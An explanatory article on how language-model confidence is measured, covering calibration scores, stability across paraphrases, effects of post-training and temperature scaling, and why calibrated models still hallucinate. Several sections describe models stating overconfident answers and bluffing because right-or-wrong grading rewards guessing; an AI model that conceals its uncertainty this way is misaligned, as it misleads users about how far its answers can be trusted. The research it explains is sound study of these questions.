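# Does a language model's certainty show that it is right? Calibration, and confidence measured over paraphrases

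## Confidence, calibration and stability: what each one measures

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every word that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. They can answer factual questions just as fluently when they are wrong as when they are right, so a reader can infer little from the prose about whether an answer is correct. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to assign an answer or claim a confidence, which is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be correct.

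There are several ways to get a confidence score from a model, and two properties of that score to check. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers with confidence 0.8 are right. Stability is how little the confidence changes when someone paraphrases the question or claim, rewording it but keeping its meaning. A model can have either property without the other, as simple arithmetic shows. People may still take stability as a sign of calibration, because they tend to trust a witness whose story stays the same however the lawyer words the question.

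### From the next word to a claim

Strictly speaking, a model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in its vocabulary the network computes a raw score z, and a function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(token i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), where the sum runs over all tokens j

To write an answer, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole sentence is therefore a product with one factor per token:

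P(sentence | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

The product of the token probabilities is the probability that the model writes exactly this string of words after this question, not the probability that the sentence is true. Each further token multiplies the product by a number that is at most 1, so a long sentence ends up with a very small probability even if it is true. A common fix is to average the logarithms of the token probabilities, which makes long and short answers comparable. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) remark in *Semantic Uncertainty* that this averaging often works but has little theory behind it.

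The deeper trouble is that one claim has many wordings, and they share the probability. Kuhn and his co-authors illustrate this with the question of what the capital of France is. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". The likeliest string has probability 0.5, which looks like a coin toss, yet the model answers Paris nine times out of ten. Now put "Rome" in place of "It's Paris" and leave the three numbers alone. "Paris" still has 0.5, and this time the claim has only 0.5 as well. Nothing in the string probabilities distinguishes the two cases. One has to know which strings mean the same thing, and then add:

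P(claim | question) = Σ P(wording | question), where the sum runs over all wordings of the claim

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) showed in *Surface Form Competition* that, without this addition, the right answer in a multiple-choice test can get a low probability because some of the probability goes to other wordings. One of their questions is what a human should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. The whirlpool bath is the only sensible choice. But the model spreads its probability over all possible strings, and much of it goes to "Bathtub", which is not on the list, leaving less for "Whirlpool bath". In a starker case, GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America. If the list has "U.S. of A." instead of "USA", "Canada" gets the higher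 probability.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competition between wordings of the same answer cannot change which option wins if the total probability of all strings off the list is smaller than the gap between the two leading options. If those options have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and strings off the list total 0.1, the winner stays the same. But 0.5 may understate the model's confidence in that answer, because some of the 0.1 may belong to the same answer worded differently.

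Even a near-synonym can move a score from one end of the scale to the other. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, used a question about a man who had practised for months for his driving test, with "devoted" as the correct description. The model's score for "devoted" was 0.04, and for the paraphrase "dedicated" it was 0.94. (Their scores for four such paraphrases sum to 1.48, so they cannot be shares of one distribution. They still show how much hangs on the choice of word.)

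Adding up the probabilities of different wordings of a claim gives the probability that the model will make that claim in some form. This probability can be high even when the claim is false, as when the model has learned a popular misconception. One has to check answers to find out whether claims with a probability of 0.9 are right 90% of the time.

### Ways to read a confidence

*Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two estimates, though the word "confidence" often covers both. P(True) is the estimated probability that a given statement is true. P(IK), for "I know", is the estimated probability that the model will answer a question correctly, based on the question without an answer. Most methods can estimate either one, though not always equally well.

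Sequence probability, the simplest method, is the product of the answer's token probabilities or the average of their logarithms. It needs no training or extra prompt, but it has all the problems caused by differences in wording.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, gave P(True) its standard form. The prompt contains the question, a proposed answer, and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". The confidence is the probability that the model assigns to the first option. Because the model answers with a single letter, probability is no longer split among different phrasings of the same answer, although the phrasing of the claim in the prompt can still affect the result. In a variant, the prompt also lists several other answers that the same model has produced.

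Kadavath and colleagues had to train the model to predict P(IK). They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training data held 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know", and an extra output on the network learned to predict the label. The target is thus the share of sampled answers that are correct, which is not quite knowledge in the everyday sense. In an example they credit to the researcher Owain Evans, a model asked to name a composite integer between 1 and 100 could have a P(IK) of about 0.75 just by guessing at random.

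Verbalized confidence is the number or phrase a model writes when asked how sure it is. Much of its appeal is that anyone with a chat window can collect it. But "95%" is generated text like the rest of the reply, and it need not match the probabilities inside the network.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true or an answer is correct. Activations are the lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text. Mahaut and colleagues trained a three-layer network as a probe on about 54,000 statements, half true and half false, using the activations from the model's 24th layer. This method requires access to the model's internals and examples already known to be true or false.

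To measure agreement, one draws several answers to the same question, or puts the question in several wordings, and counts how many answers say the same thing. If seven out of ten do, the score is 0.7. The counting is difficult because "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" must count as the same answer. Kuhn and colleagues used a smaller language model to test whether each answer implies the other, given the question, and treated two answers as equivalent only if the implication held both ways. When they labelled 300 answers by hand to check this test, it was right in 92.7% of cases on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. So any agreement score includes a few grouping errors, whether or not the answers are factually correct.

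The methods can give different numbers for the same answer. A model might write "95%" beneath an answer it produces in only six out of ten samples. The statement that a model is "90% confident" is therefore incomplete without the method used to measure confidence.

### Calibration, and three ways to score it

The usual definition comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, who worked mainly with image classifiers. Out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right, and the same should hold at every other level:

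P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

No finite set of answers can settle this exactly, since hardly any two answers share precisely the same confidence. In practice one sorts the answers into groups, or bins, by confidence, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its size:

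ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Here n(b) is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number of answers. Guo and colleagues divided the confidence scale into bins of equal width, while Kadavath's team used ten bins with an equal number of predictions in each. The two methods can give somewhat different values on the same data, so figures from papers that use different methods may not be directly comparable.

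Suppose a model gives 100 answers with confidence 0.9, and 70 of them are right. It gives another 100 with confidence 0.6, and 60 of those are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0. Each group has weight one half, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.10.

The Brier score is older than any of this. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, introduced it for rain forecasts. For right and wrong answers, in the form now common, it is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

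Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (confidence − outcome)²

Lower is better. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) Brier added up the squares for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his scores ran from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones. He wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to write down something other than what they thought. A line of algebra shows why it works. If an answer is right with probability q and the stated confidence is c, the expected score is

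q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term does not depend on c, and the first is smallest when c equals q. Exaggeration and false modesty both cost points.

The hundred answers at 0.9 confidence contribute 70 × 0.1² + 30 × 0.9² = 25, of which 24.3 comes from the 30 wrong answers. The hundred at 0.6 contribute 60 × 0.4² + 40 × 0.6² = 24. The Brier score for all 200 answers is 49/200, or 0.245.

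AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination and ignores the size of the numbers altogether. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where a tie counts as half:

AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

The 130 right answers and 70 wrong ones form 9,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 70 × 40 = 2,800 of them, the right answer has confidence 0.9 and the wrong one 0.6. Another 70 × 30 + 60 × 40 = 4,500 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives 5,050/9,100, or about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance level, so confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones here.

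It helps to see what happens to the scores if someone corrects the confidences and leaves the answers as they are:

| Confidence given to the two hundreds | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.55 |
| 0.65 for all 200 answers | 0 | 0.228 | 0.50 |

Lowering 0.9 to 0.7 brings the calibration error to zero but does not improve discrimination. Assigning 0.65, the overall share of right answers, to every answer also gives an ECE of zero and a better Brier score than the original confidences, but a single confidence for every answer is useless for deciding which ones to trust. Brier saw in his own work that a good match between stated and observed frequencies does not by itself make forecasts useful, and that the most useful ones tend to lie near 0 or 1.

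All three scores require knowing which answers are right, and each describes a set of answers, not a single one. A calibrated model can give 0.9 to an answer that turns out false, because one in ten such answers should be false. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) groups sampled answers by meaning, takes the share of the largest group as the confidence, and defines calibration over a whole collection of questions. Models that have had only their initial training on text often do well by this standard, but a model that is calibrated on trivia may be poorly calibrated on arithmetic.

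### Stability, and how it differs

Confidence in a fact should stay the same when the fact is reworded. Mahaut and colleagues argue that somebody who is certain that "Paris is a city in France" is true will not start to doubt it on reading "Paris is a French city". One way to measure any change is the standard deviation of the confidence over a set of paraphrases. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) average this standard deviation over many questions and subtract the result from 1, so that 1 means no variation. They call the effect of rewording the prompt "robustness" and the effect of rewording the answer "stability"; stability in the broad sense covers both.

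This example uses two claims, each worded five ways, with invented confidence values. The first, "Sydney is the capital of Australia", is false, and the second, "George Rankin was a politician", is true but less well known.

| Claim | Confidence in five wordings | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney (false) | 0.95, 0.94, 0.96, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | about 0.006 |
| Rankin (true) | 0.9, 0.5, 0.7, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.2 |

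The false Sydney claim scores higher on stability than the Rankin claim, 0.994 against 0.8 on a scale that runs up to 1, but its mean squared error is also higher, at about 0.90 against 0.20. More paraphrases would not help, because averaging over wordings removes only the part of the error that varies with the wording, and hardly any of the Sydney error does. Fifty more would give a more precise estimate of the average confidence, 0.95, but would not bring it closer to 0, the correct value for a false claim.

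Two claims are too few to show whether the model is badly calibrated, though. It might give 0.95 to a hundred claims, of which 95 are true and the one about Sydney is among the five that are false. Stability, by contrast, can be computed for a single claim, without knowing whether the claim is true. Xia and colleagues consider this a practical advantage where judging correctness is expensive or unreliable, for example when the right answer changes over time. But because stability is computed without checking the facts, it cannot by itself show whether a claim is true. If stability is related to truth, that is because of a regularity in how models behave, which has to be tested on questions with known answers.

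The 200 answers from before show that calibration and stability don't imply each other. If the model gives the same confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 under every wording, it is perfectly stable, but its ECE is still 0.10. Now suppose that one wording of the questions yields 0.65 for every answer, and another yields 0.7 for the first hundred and 0.6 for the second. The model is perfectly calibrated under both wordings, yet every confidence changes between them.

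For any one question, then, there are four possibilities:

| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence is stable | Rewording changes little, and trust in the answer would pay off | Rewording changes little, and the error stays hidden, as with Sydney |
| Confidence is unstable | The model has the right answer, but its confidence depends on the phrasing, as with Rankin | The confidence wavers, and a few paraphrases are enough to raise suspicion |

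Rephrasing a question shows whether a model's confidence is stable, but the user wants to know whether the answer is right. Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers come with high, stable confidence. If 540 of them are right, stability is a decent guide, and a user who relies on it will be wrong one time in ten. If only 360 are right, the user will be wrong four times in ten, yet the stability scores could be identical in both cases. We therefore need to know how often each of the four combinations of stability and correctness occurs to judge how useful stability is as a guide.

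## How well a model's own probabilities match its accuracy

When a question's wording is fixed, how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy depends on the model's stage of training and on how the confidence is measured. After its initial training on text, a model often has probabilities close to its accuracy. The percentages that a finished chatbot writes in its replies are often too high, though some recent models do much better.

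### The first measurements, and a repair by paraphrase

In 2020 Jiang and colleagues tested whether the probabilities from the largest public language models could serve as measures of confidence. They mainly used T5, which was trained to fill in missing stretches of web text, and UnifiedQA, which is T5 trained further on question-answering data. For each multiple-choice question, they computed the probability the model gave to the full text of each option, then divided it by the total for all options so that the confidences added up to 1.

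UnifiedQA picked the right option 76.9% of the time on one collection of tests, with an ECE of 0.095. On a harder collection it was right 43.7% of the time, and the ECE rose to 0.222. Most of its confidences were close to 0 or 1, whether or not it was right. When asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, it gave "respiration" a confidence of 1.00 and the correct answer, "photosynthesis", 0.00.

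One repair they tried was paraphrasing the answer options. They translated each option into German and back to get up to 100 rewordings, kept the five most frequent, and added up their probabilities. On a version of UnifiedQA that they had already retrained to compare options, paraphrasing lowered the ECE from 0.057 to 0.051 on the easier tests and from 0.144 to 0.122 on the harder ones. Paraphrasing made no difference on questions whose answers had to come from a passage, and using more than ten paraphrases added little.

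The small gain makes sense. Adding up the probabilities of an answer's different wordings recovers probability that was split among them. But if the correct answer is "photosynthesis" and the model puts all its probability on "respiration", the synonyms of "photosynthesis" have no probability to add.

On the harder tests a cruder method did better. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues had applied to image classifiers, divides every raw score by a constant T before the softmax:

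P(option i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and a T below 1 spreads them apart. Researchers choose T using questions with known answers, then keep it fixed. This lowered the ECE on the harder tests from 0.144 to 0.075. But a temperature that suits one set of questions may not suit another. When Jiang and colleagues combined their methods, the temperature fitted on the training datasets was 1.35, while the best value for the test datasets was 1.13, so the correction went too far and made the overconfident model underconfident.

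*Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) reports the same limit for BERT and RoBERTa, two smaller networks used to classify text. Temperature scaling helped on data like the training data, but on unfamiliar data label smoothing helped instead. Label smoothing means training the network towards a target somewhat below 1 for the correct label.

### Lettered options, P(True) and P(IK)

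Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues reported much better calibration. They tested four models trained only to predict text, with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). The prompt listed the options under letters, and a model's confidence in an option was the probability it assigned to that option's letter. Jiang's models were also given the options, but their confidence came from the probability of the answer's words, which depends on how the answer is phrased.

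In the lettered format, the largest model's probabilities were close to its accuracy on the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection, and on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The same was true on LogiQA, which was hard for the models, and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt. The models were also larger than Jiang's and trained differently, so we can't tell how much of the improvement over Jiang's results came from the format.

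Choosing among options is easier than judging a claim, because the model only has to compare the options and one of them is sure to be right. When Kadavath's team replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell. Even the largest model chose the new option too rarely, and showing it twenty solved examples didn't fix this.

Judging single answers as true or false worked better. When humans wrote the answers and half were correct, the largest model's P(True), the probability it gave that an answer was true, was well calibrated except near 0 and 1. There it was overconfident, so its most certain judgments were wrong more often than its probabilities implied.

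The models had more difficulty judging answers they had produced themselves. Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) tended to be near 0.5 and was poorly calibrated. Adding examples improved calibration more than discrimination. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, at least for short answers. With these aids, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right substantially more often than answers overall.

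P(IK), the estimate made from the question alone, was a test of how well self-assessment carries over to new tasks. Kadavath and colleagues trained one version on trivia questions only and another on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and Python programming. Neither version saw the school mathematics problems during training. For the largest model the results were:

| Test questions | Trained on trivia: AUROC / Brier score | Trained on four tasks: AUROC / Brier score |
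|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| Python programming | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| School mathematics | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

On arithmetic problems, P(IK) after training on trivia alone separated those the model could solve from those it couldn't (AUROC 0.928), but its values were poorly calibrated. Adding arithmetic to the training reduced the Brier score from 0.194 to 0.042. On story completion, the trivia-trained version gave low values throughout. On school mathematics, training on more tasks changed underconfidence into overconfidence.

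P(IK) may reflect which questions are hard for everybody rather than what the model itself knows. Kadavath's team compared two models of similar ability with different training data, and each predicted its own successes slightly better than the other's.

### What post-training does to the probabilities

The models behind chatbots go through post-training, a second stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge answers and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is the standard evidence that post-training harms calibration. On a subset of MMLU, the ECE of GPT-4's letter probabilities was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after it.

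An average gap of seven points can understate the error in a model's chosen answers, because the plots in the GPT-4 report cover the probabilities of all four options. Suppose a model gives its choice a probability of 0.95 and is right 80% of the time, a gap of 0.15. The other three options share the remaining 0.05, but one of them is right 20% of the time, so their average gap is 0.05. The mean gap over all four options is 0.075, half the gap for the answer a user would see.

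The same probability can also correspond to very different accuracy in different models. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), when GPT-4 gave its answer to a US medical licensing question a probability of about 0.96, the answer was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

Why would post-training push probabilities to extremes? Take a question where, on the evidence available to the model, option A is right with probability 0.7 and option B with 0.3, and let x be the probability that the model gives to A. Initial training minimizes the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually comes next:

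expected loss = −0.7 log x − 0.3 log(1 − x)

This is smallest at x = 0.7, where it is about 0.61. At x = 0.9 it is 0.76. Now suppose that training instead pays one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one:

expected reward = 0.7x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.3 + 0.4x

Suppose answer A is right with probability 0.7, and a model gets one point for each right answer. The more often the model picks A, the higher its average reward. It averages 0.7 points if it always picks A, and 0.58 if it picks A with probability 0.7, matching the chance that A is right. Kadavath and colleagues also say that reinforcement learning tends to collapse a model's predictions towards the behaviour that earns the most reward.

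A comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B by Nakkiran and colleagues fits this account. One was only pretrained, one was further trained to imitate example answers, and one had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The first two, whose training used the same kind of loss, were better calibrated than the third, which was significantly miscalibrated. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found that DPO gave the worst calibration of the four methods it compared.

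However, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that post-trained versions of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba, had lower ECE and higher AUROC than the pretrained versions, at every size and for all three ways of estimating confidence in the study. Post-training methods vary, and only some of them reward extreme probabilities. Pretrained models may also give poor answers when asked about their confidence, so that post-training makes the measurement more accurate. Either way, one shouldn't assume that a post-trained model is worse calibrated than its base model without measuring it.

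### What temperature scaling can and cannot repair

An RLHF model tested by Kadavath et al. looked very poorly calibrated, but the same temperature, T = 2.5, largely fixed this on three different evaluations. The model's scores therefore still held useful information but were too far apart. With two options, T = 2.5 lowers a confidence of 0.95 to 0.76 and one of 0.99 to 0.86.

The correction adjusts confidence without regard to whether a claim is true. If the false claim about Sydney and some true claim both have a confidence of 0.95, both drop to 0.76. With two options, all the confidences stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. With more options, the order between questions can shift slightly, but the favoured answer to each question stays the same, whether or not it is right. A single temperature also can't correct both overconfidence on one subject and underconfidence on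 another.

Temperature scaling can make a model's confidence look more stable across paraphrases without changing how the model reacts to wording. If a claim has a confidence of 0.9 in one wording and 0.3 in another, scaling at T = 2.5 changes these to about 0.71 and 0.42, which shrinks the gap from 0.60 to 0.29. Comparing the stability of two models therefore requires confidences on comparable scales.

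Fitting a temperature normally requires questions with known answers. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) describes a method that uses a pretrained model's confidence as the reference instead. With Gemma-3-12B as the reference, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 21.2% to 7.0%. On a set of medical questions, the ECE of a Llama-3.1-8B model trained by imitation and then by DPO fell from 25.2% to 5.4%. However, if the pretrained model is badly calibrated on some subject, copying its confidence also copies the miscalibration.

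### Why a calibrated model still states falsehoods

The arithmetic with 0.7 and 0.3 explains calibration for one question with two options. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general argument, which also explains why calibration doesn't prevent false statements.

Kalai and colleagues start with the training loss. Suppose a model puts 0.7 of its total probability on the strings whose individual probabilities exceed some threshold, but these strings make up only 0.6 of real text. If we multiply their probabilities by a factor s and rescale all probabilities to sum to 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s at s = 1 is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. Making s slightly smaller than 1 therefore lowers the loss. The researchers call the size of the difference between the two shares δ, and argue that training should leave it small in any network flexible enough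 to learn such a simple adjustment.

This is a weak form of calibration. It concerns only one threshold, and a model that gave every string the same probability would satisfy it. It also concerns how likely a piece of text is rather than whether an answer is correct.

Nakkiran and colleagues apply this idea to the meanings of answers. Suppose a model gives an answer a total probability of 70% across all its wordings, but is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of all those wordings would then reduce the loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no such adjustment would reduce the loss. They conjecture that training finds these adjustments, and support this with partial proofs and experiments. The conjecture requires that the network can predict, before it writes the first word, how its answers would divide among the possible meanings.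 This is plausible when the question is the capital of France, but much less so when it requires a long calculation.

One study tested calibration in more than 650 evaluations of open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, sampling 50 answers to each question. Two of the four question sets were mathematical and two were factual, including SimpleQA, whose questions were chosen to be hard for OpenAI's models at the time. Pretrained models that answered directly were well calibrated in nearly every case, and their size hardly mattered. The same models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step before answering mathematics questions. On school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 samples disagreed with it. Post-trained models were often overconfident.

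A pretrained model can be well calibrated and still be wrong, and Kalai and colleagues show that for some facts it has to be. Their example is birthdays, which can't be worked out from a person's name. If a person's birthday was not in the training data, a calibrated model should give each date a probability of about 1/365. Whatever date it then writes is almost certainly wrong, even though its probability was accurate. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

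The general result compares writing with sorting. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and use the model to sort them by whether its probability for a statement exceeds 1 divided by the number of possible errors. Then:

share of errors in the model's output ≥ 2 × (share of statements sorted wrongly) − (number of valid strings / number of error strings) − δ

For patternless facts that the model hasn't learned, it can sort right answers from wrong ones little better than by guessing. There are far more wrong dates than right ones, so the second term is small. The model can therefore avoid errors only if δ is large, which means it is poorly calibrated in this sense.

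As a rule of thumb, the error rate for facts of this kind should be at least about the share of training examples whose fact occurs exactly once. The full bound subtracts three terms from that share: δ; 2 divided by the number of wrong answers; and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples, 364 wrong dates and a share of 20%, a perfectly calibrated model (δ = 0) would have an error rate of at least about 18%.

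The theorem shows a conflict between truthfulness and imitating text, but not between truthfulness and well-calibrated confidence. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database and a calculator could answer what it has stored, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never state a falsehood. By their definition it would be miscalibrated, because its output doesn't resemble the text it learned from. Yet it could attach perfectly calibrated confidences to the answers it gives.

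The mathematics also assumes that the training text contains no mistakes. Somebody who repeated the birthday question would have noticed that the three answers differed. But if the training text contains a popular misconception, the model may give the same wrong answer each time, so repeating the question would not reveal the error.

### Grading that makes guessing pay

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance where a text predictor would make something up. Kalai and colleagues argue that it fails to do this because of how models are tested. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Under this grading, a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero.

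They propose to state a confidence threshold t in the question and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. For an answer that is right with probability q,

expected score = q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t gives q(1 − t) − (1 − q)t, which is simply q − t. Answering therefore pays exactly when q is above t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for the middle case, but its formula gives 3.) The average scores for answering are:

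| Chance that the answer is right | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

A model that answers in the cells with values above zero and abstains in the others has what the paper calls behavioural calibration. We can test for this without asking the model to state its confidence as a number, by comparing how often it answers and how often it errs at different thresholds.

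The rule rewards a model for abstaining when it is uncertain, but it doesn't make an overconfident model uncertain. A model that gives the wrong answer "Sydney" a probability of 0.95 would still answer at t = 0.9 and lose nine points. Repeated penalties during training might correct that error, or might only teach the model to abstain more often on every question.

The algebra shows that right-or-wrong grading makes guessing the best strategy, but the claim that such grading is why today's models bluff is also less certain. It is inferred from the survey of benchmarks and from GPT-4's loss of calibration, not from an experiment that trains one model under each grading scheme. The better calibration of post-trained Qwen3 suggests that ordinary post-training doesn't always harm calibration. The paper acknowledges that its framework treats a trivial slip and a dangerous falsehood alike and has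 no place for a partly hedged answer. According to the paper, search tools probably won't solve the problem, since guessing still scores better than admitting uncertainty whenever a search fails.

### Training for calibrated confidence

Changing the tests is slow, so another option is to change the training. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* fine-tunes a model again after preference training, with calibration as part of the objective. Its method had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the four methods it compared.

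Another possibility is to build a Brier penalty into the reward. The model answers, states a confidence c, and receives one point for a right answer minus the squared distance between c and the outcome. If the answer is right with probability q, the expected reward is

q − [(c − q)² + q(1 − q)] = q² − (c − q)²

The model earns the most reward by stating c = q, which gives a reward of q². Since q² grows with q, the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right. This reward therefore encourages both accuracy and honest confidence, which conflict when only right answers count. Kalai and colleagues cite an attempt by Damani and colleagues (2025) to train language models with rewards that go beyond right or wrong. Even a perfect reward, however, calibrates the model only on questions like those in training, and the P(IK) results show how badly calibration can carry over to other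 questions.

### The confidence that current models state

Companies often don't share the token probabilities of their best models, so most recent measurements on those models use verbalized confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each, and asked for an answer and a probability. A quarter of the questions were about details that only someone who had been there could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The others covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation and the wording of well-known books.

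Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the fifteen models did worse. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, though it is from the same generation as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Within the GPT-5 family, the score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but the high setting brought no further gain (0.121).

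The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time. If it had stated 82.7% confidence in every answer, its score would have been 0.827 × 0.173, or about 0.143. Its actual score of 0.103 is lower, and therefore better, so its confidence helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question was right only 70.5% of the time but scored 0.105. Stating 70.5% confidence in every answer would have given the volunteer 0.208, so the volunteer's confidence added far more information than the model's. But this comparison covers only one person and 200 questions.

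Calibration looks worse on harder questions. *HLE-Verified* (2026) is a corrected edition of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, and measures calibration error from the confidence that models report. The error was 45 points for GPT-5.2 on the original questions and 36 on the corrected set. For Claude Opus 4.6 it was 40 and 32. Among the questions that needed revision, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28 points. Some of the apparent overconfidence therefore came from mistakes in the answer key, which caused confident correct answers to be marked wrong, but much of it remained after the corrections.

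Stated confidence can also rank a model's chances on problems that nobody has solved. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, chose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, and gave each a probability of success. After an audit removed 13, it tried the other 87. Its stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.714, a fair result given that the model had already excluded conjectures it rated below 50%.

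On ordinary questions, a model's stated confidence can vary so little that it barely helps separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence between 90% and 100% for almost all its answers. In the study's "clean" condition, 123 answers fell in that range. Their average stated confidence was 98.5%, but 83% were right. The 21 wrong answers had about the same stated confidence as the 102 right ones. Burying the evidence lowered the average only to 98.4%, with 81% right. If a model states 98% for nearly every answer, it will probably do the same for most paraphrases, so its confidence will look very stable whether or not the answer is right.

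## How confidence in one fact varies with its wording

Some methods of estimating a model's confidence give a wider range of values than the percentages a chatbot states, so the wording can affect them more. In 2024 Mahaut and colleagues measured the effect of wording on eight open models of the 2023 generation: two sizes of Falcon, Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral, each with and without instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions). Their methods worked about equally well whichever paraphrases they used, but rewording a single fact could move the confidence in it from one end of the scale to the other.

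### Five estimators on the same facts

The statements for P(True) came from LAMA T-REx, a collection of Wikipedia facts, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object. Each true statement was paired with a false one by swapping in another object of the same kind, so that Victor Hugo was born in China instead of France. The test set had 13,600 statements, half of them true. The questions for P(IK) came from PopQA, a set of 14,000 short questions. A question counted as known if the model answered it correctly when it always picked the most likely next token. Only 11% to 27% of the questions counted as known, depending on the model.

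The researchers compared four measures of a model's confidence: the output of a trained probe, the sequence probability, a confidence the model stated on a scale from 1 to 10, and the probability of "Yes" when the prompt asked whether the statement was true or whether the model knew the answer. For questions, they also measured agreement among ten sampled answers.

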